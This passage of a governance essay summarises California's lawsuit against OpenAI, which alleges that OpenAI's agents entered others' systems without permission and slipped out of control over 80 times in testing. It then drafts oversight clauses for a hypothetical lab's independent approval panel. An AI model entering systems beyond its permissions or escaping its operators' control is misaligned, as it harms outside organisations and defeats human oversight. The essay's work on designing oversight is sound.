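IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the state's two claims. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. Under public nuisance law, it argues that unsafe testing has too little social value to justify the danger to companies, public bodies and people online. The complaint also says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents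 more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents were cyberattacks.

The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, return money or property gained through unfair competition, and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that is supposed to oversee the company. If a court counted 80 violations against each, the penalties would total only $400,000, but a different way of counting could make them much larger. The court orders would probably matter more, because a judge could require OpenAI to meet conditions before it ran certain tests.

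OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, including detailed technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards. Bonta's office disputes that the effort was transparent. According to the L.A. Times, the office said OpenAI hasn't answered detailed questions about the incidents, so the full extent of the problem is unknown. As of mid-November 2026, no court had ruled on either claim.

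The case also shows why a keyholder needs its own remedy. The state sued in November over a breach in July, and a trial could take years. The panel couldn't wait that long if it found Ostrel using an unapproved model internally.

### Suspension

Requiring the lab to suspend an unapproved model is quicker than a lawsuit and removes the benefit of bypassing approval. Its cost to the lab also rises with the model's value, whereas a fixed fine is the same however serious the breach. The lab should have to suspend the model within a set number of hours after anyone responsible there learns of the breach, even if the panel hasn't noticed it.

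Switching off an unapproved model isn't always enough. If Ostrel's agents had used Ostrel-4R without consent to write training code for Ostrel-5, Ostrel would keep the benefit in Ostrel-5. The suspension therefore has to cover any model that the unapproved one helped to build, until the panel has examined that model. This could delay a flagship by months, which gives a lab a strong reason not to use a model without approval.

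Switching off an unapproved version of the assistant overnight could also hurt customers who did nothing wrong, and might harm patients if a hospital relied on it. Ostrel could usually restore the last approved configuration under paragraph 15. If it couldn't, the panel could let the customer keep using the unapproved version for a few weeks under supervision, provided Ostrel earned nothing from it.

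### The terms a keyholder needs

The NRC is a useful model for access and funding. Its on-site inspectors see monitoring data in real time, as Kwon and Casper note. NRC rules also forbid a plant's staff to tell others at the plant that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. At Ostrel, a few minutes' warning would be enough to delete a file or switch off a server, so the panel needs the same rule. The NRC recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it licenses, but those companies can't refuse to pay when an inspection goes badly.

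No law guarantees the budget of a panel set up by contract, so Ostrel should pay in advance. Three years' funding in a trust would let the panel keep working through a long dispute. Suppose the three members, five technical staff and their equipment cost $5 million a year. At $2 per chip-hour, Ostrel's chips cost about $1.7 billion a year, so the panel would add roughly 0.3% to that.

Six more paragraphs would put these terms into Ostrel's clause:

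31. The panel's assessors may enter any site where Ostrel, an affiliate or a partner keeps or runs a covered model, at any hour and without notice. Nobody may warn others at the site. Assessors may see all code and model architectures, and may question anyone in private.
32. The panel hires its own technical staff. Ostrel must keep three years of the panel's budget in a trust on which only the panel can draw.
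33. Each member serves a single six-year term. Only an independent arbitrator may remove a member, for misconduct or incapacity. Members and staff may not own shares in Ostrel or its competitors, or do other business with them, during their service or for two years afterwards.
34. Anyone who works for Ostrel, including contractors, may report to the panel in confidence through a channel that the panel runs. Ostrel may not punish them for it. Whenever Ostrel dismisses someone who worked on covered models or the machines that run them, it must send the panel its reasons in writing. The arbitrator may order compensation or reinstatement.
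35. If anyone uses a covered model without the necessary consent, Ostrel must stop that use within 24 hours of learning of it and preserve all records. No model that the unapproved one helped to build may run outside contained research until the panel approves it.
36. For a deliberate breach, Ostrel must pay 1% of its annual revenue to a charity that neither Ostrel nor the panel controls.

Paragraph 34 requires reasons for every such dismissal because Ostrel shouldn't know who has spoken to the panel. The panel can compare each dismissal with its own confidential list and, if the person agrees, take the case to the arbitrator. The penalty in paragraph 36 goes to a charity because a panel that kept the money would have a motive to find breaches.

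Under these terms, a technician who noticed that a server marked as broken was drawing full power could report it that evening. An assessor could be at the rack the next morning, before anyone in the chief executive's office knew about the report. The panel would have the server's files, the technician's account and a register signed by the chief executive that did not list the model.

### Who checks the keyholder

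The safeguards that protect an honest panel from Ostrel would also protect a bad one. Members with secure terms and money could approve whatever Ostrel wanted because they admired its leaders or hoped for jobs there after the two years ended. They could also block changes out of hostility, favour a competitor or demand changes that suited their own politics. A government keyholder would have even more room for abuse, since it could threaten to refuse a model unless the lab made it friendlier to the people in power.

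A regulator can be captured even if it is a public body. The US aviation regulator had authorised some Boeing employees to act on its behalf, and in 2020 a US House committee reported that in several cases these employees had failed to pass on important information about the 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed. Ostrel's classifiers are in a similar position, because they apply the panel's rule but Ostrel pays them.

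Using several keyholders reduces the risk that one bad keyholder decides alone. Suppose each keyholder has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous change and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a safe one, and their errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Dangerous change gets through | Safe change gets blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 10% | 10% |
| Three keyholders, all must consent | 0.1% | 27% |
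| Three keyholders, two must consent | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Requiring all three keyholders to consent gives the best protection against capture, but it lets a single keyholder block any change. Two out of three is a better default, and the rule could require all three for the few changes that would be hardest to undo, such as letting a model help to train its successor. The figures depend on the keyholders being independent, though. Ostrel's three panel members already vote, but they share a contract, staff and evidence, so they may all make the same mistake. Independent keyholders would need different appointers and their own technical staff, which would multiply the cost and slow every decision.

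Each additional keyholder is also another place from which secrets can leak. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen an access key for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believed they reached no sensitive information. A keyholder that reads architectures and training data is a more valuable target than METR, so it should do so on machines inside the lab wherever it can.

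If the panel publishes its reasons, outsiders can see whether it regularly refuses to let Ostrel make changes that other labs have made safely, or approves everything within a day. Ostrel can ask for redactions, but someone else should decide on them, because Ostrel could otherwise remove whatever explained a refusal.

Appeals need more care, because a lab will appeal only when the panel refuses. Over time, members would learn that refusals bring lawyers and consents bring no trouble, and they might start to consent too easily. Someone therefore has to be able to appeal against a consent too. At Ostrel, the outside body that keeps a copy of the log under paragraph 27 could do this, since it already holds the record of approved changes. Two final paragraphs would cover these points:

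37. The panel must publish each decision and its reasons within 30 days. The arbitrator decides any dispute over redactions. Ostrel may appeal to the arbitrator against a refusal, and the outside body in paragraph 27 may appeal against a consent. The arbitrator must rule within 30 days, and until then the change may not take effect.
38. Nobody may amend or end this agreement without the consent of both the panel and the outside body.

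Under paragraph 38, a board that includes the chief executive couldn't narrow the panel's powers just by following the correct procedure. The panel couldn't widen its own powers either, because Ostrel is a party to the agreement and would also have to consent.
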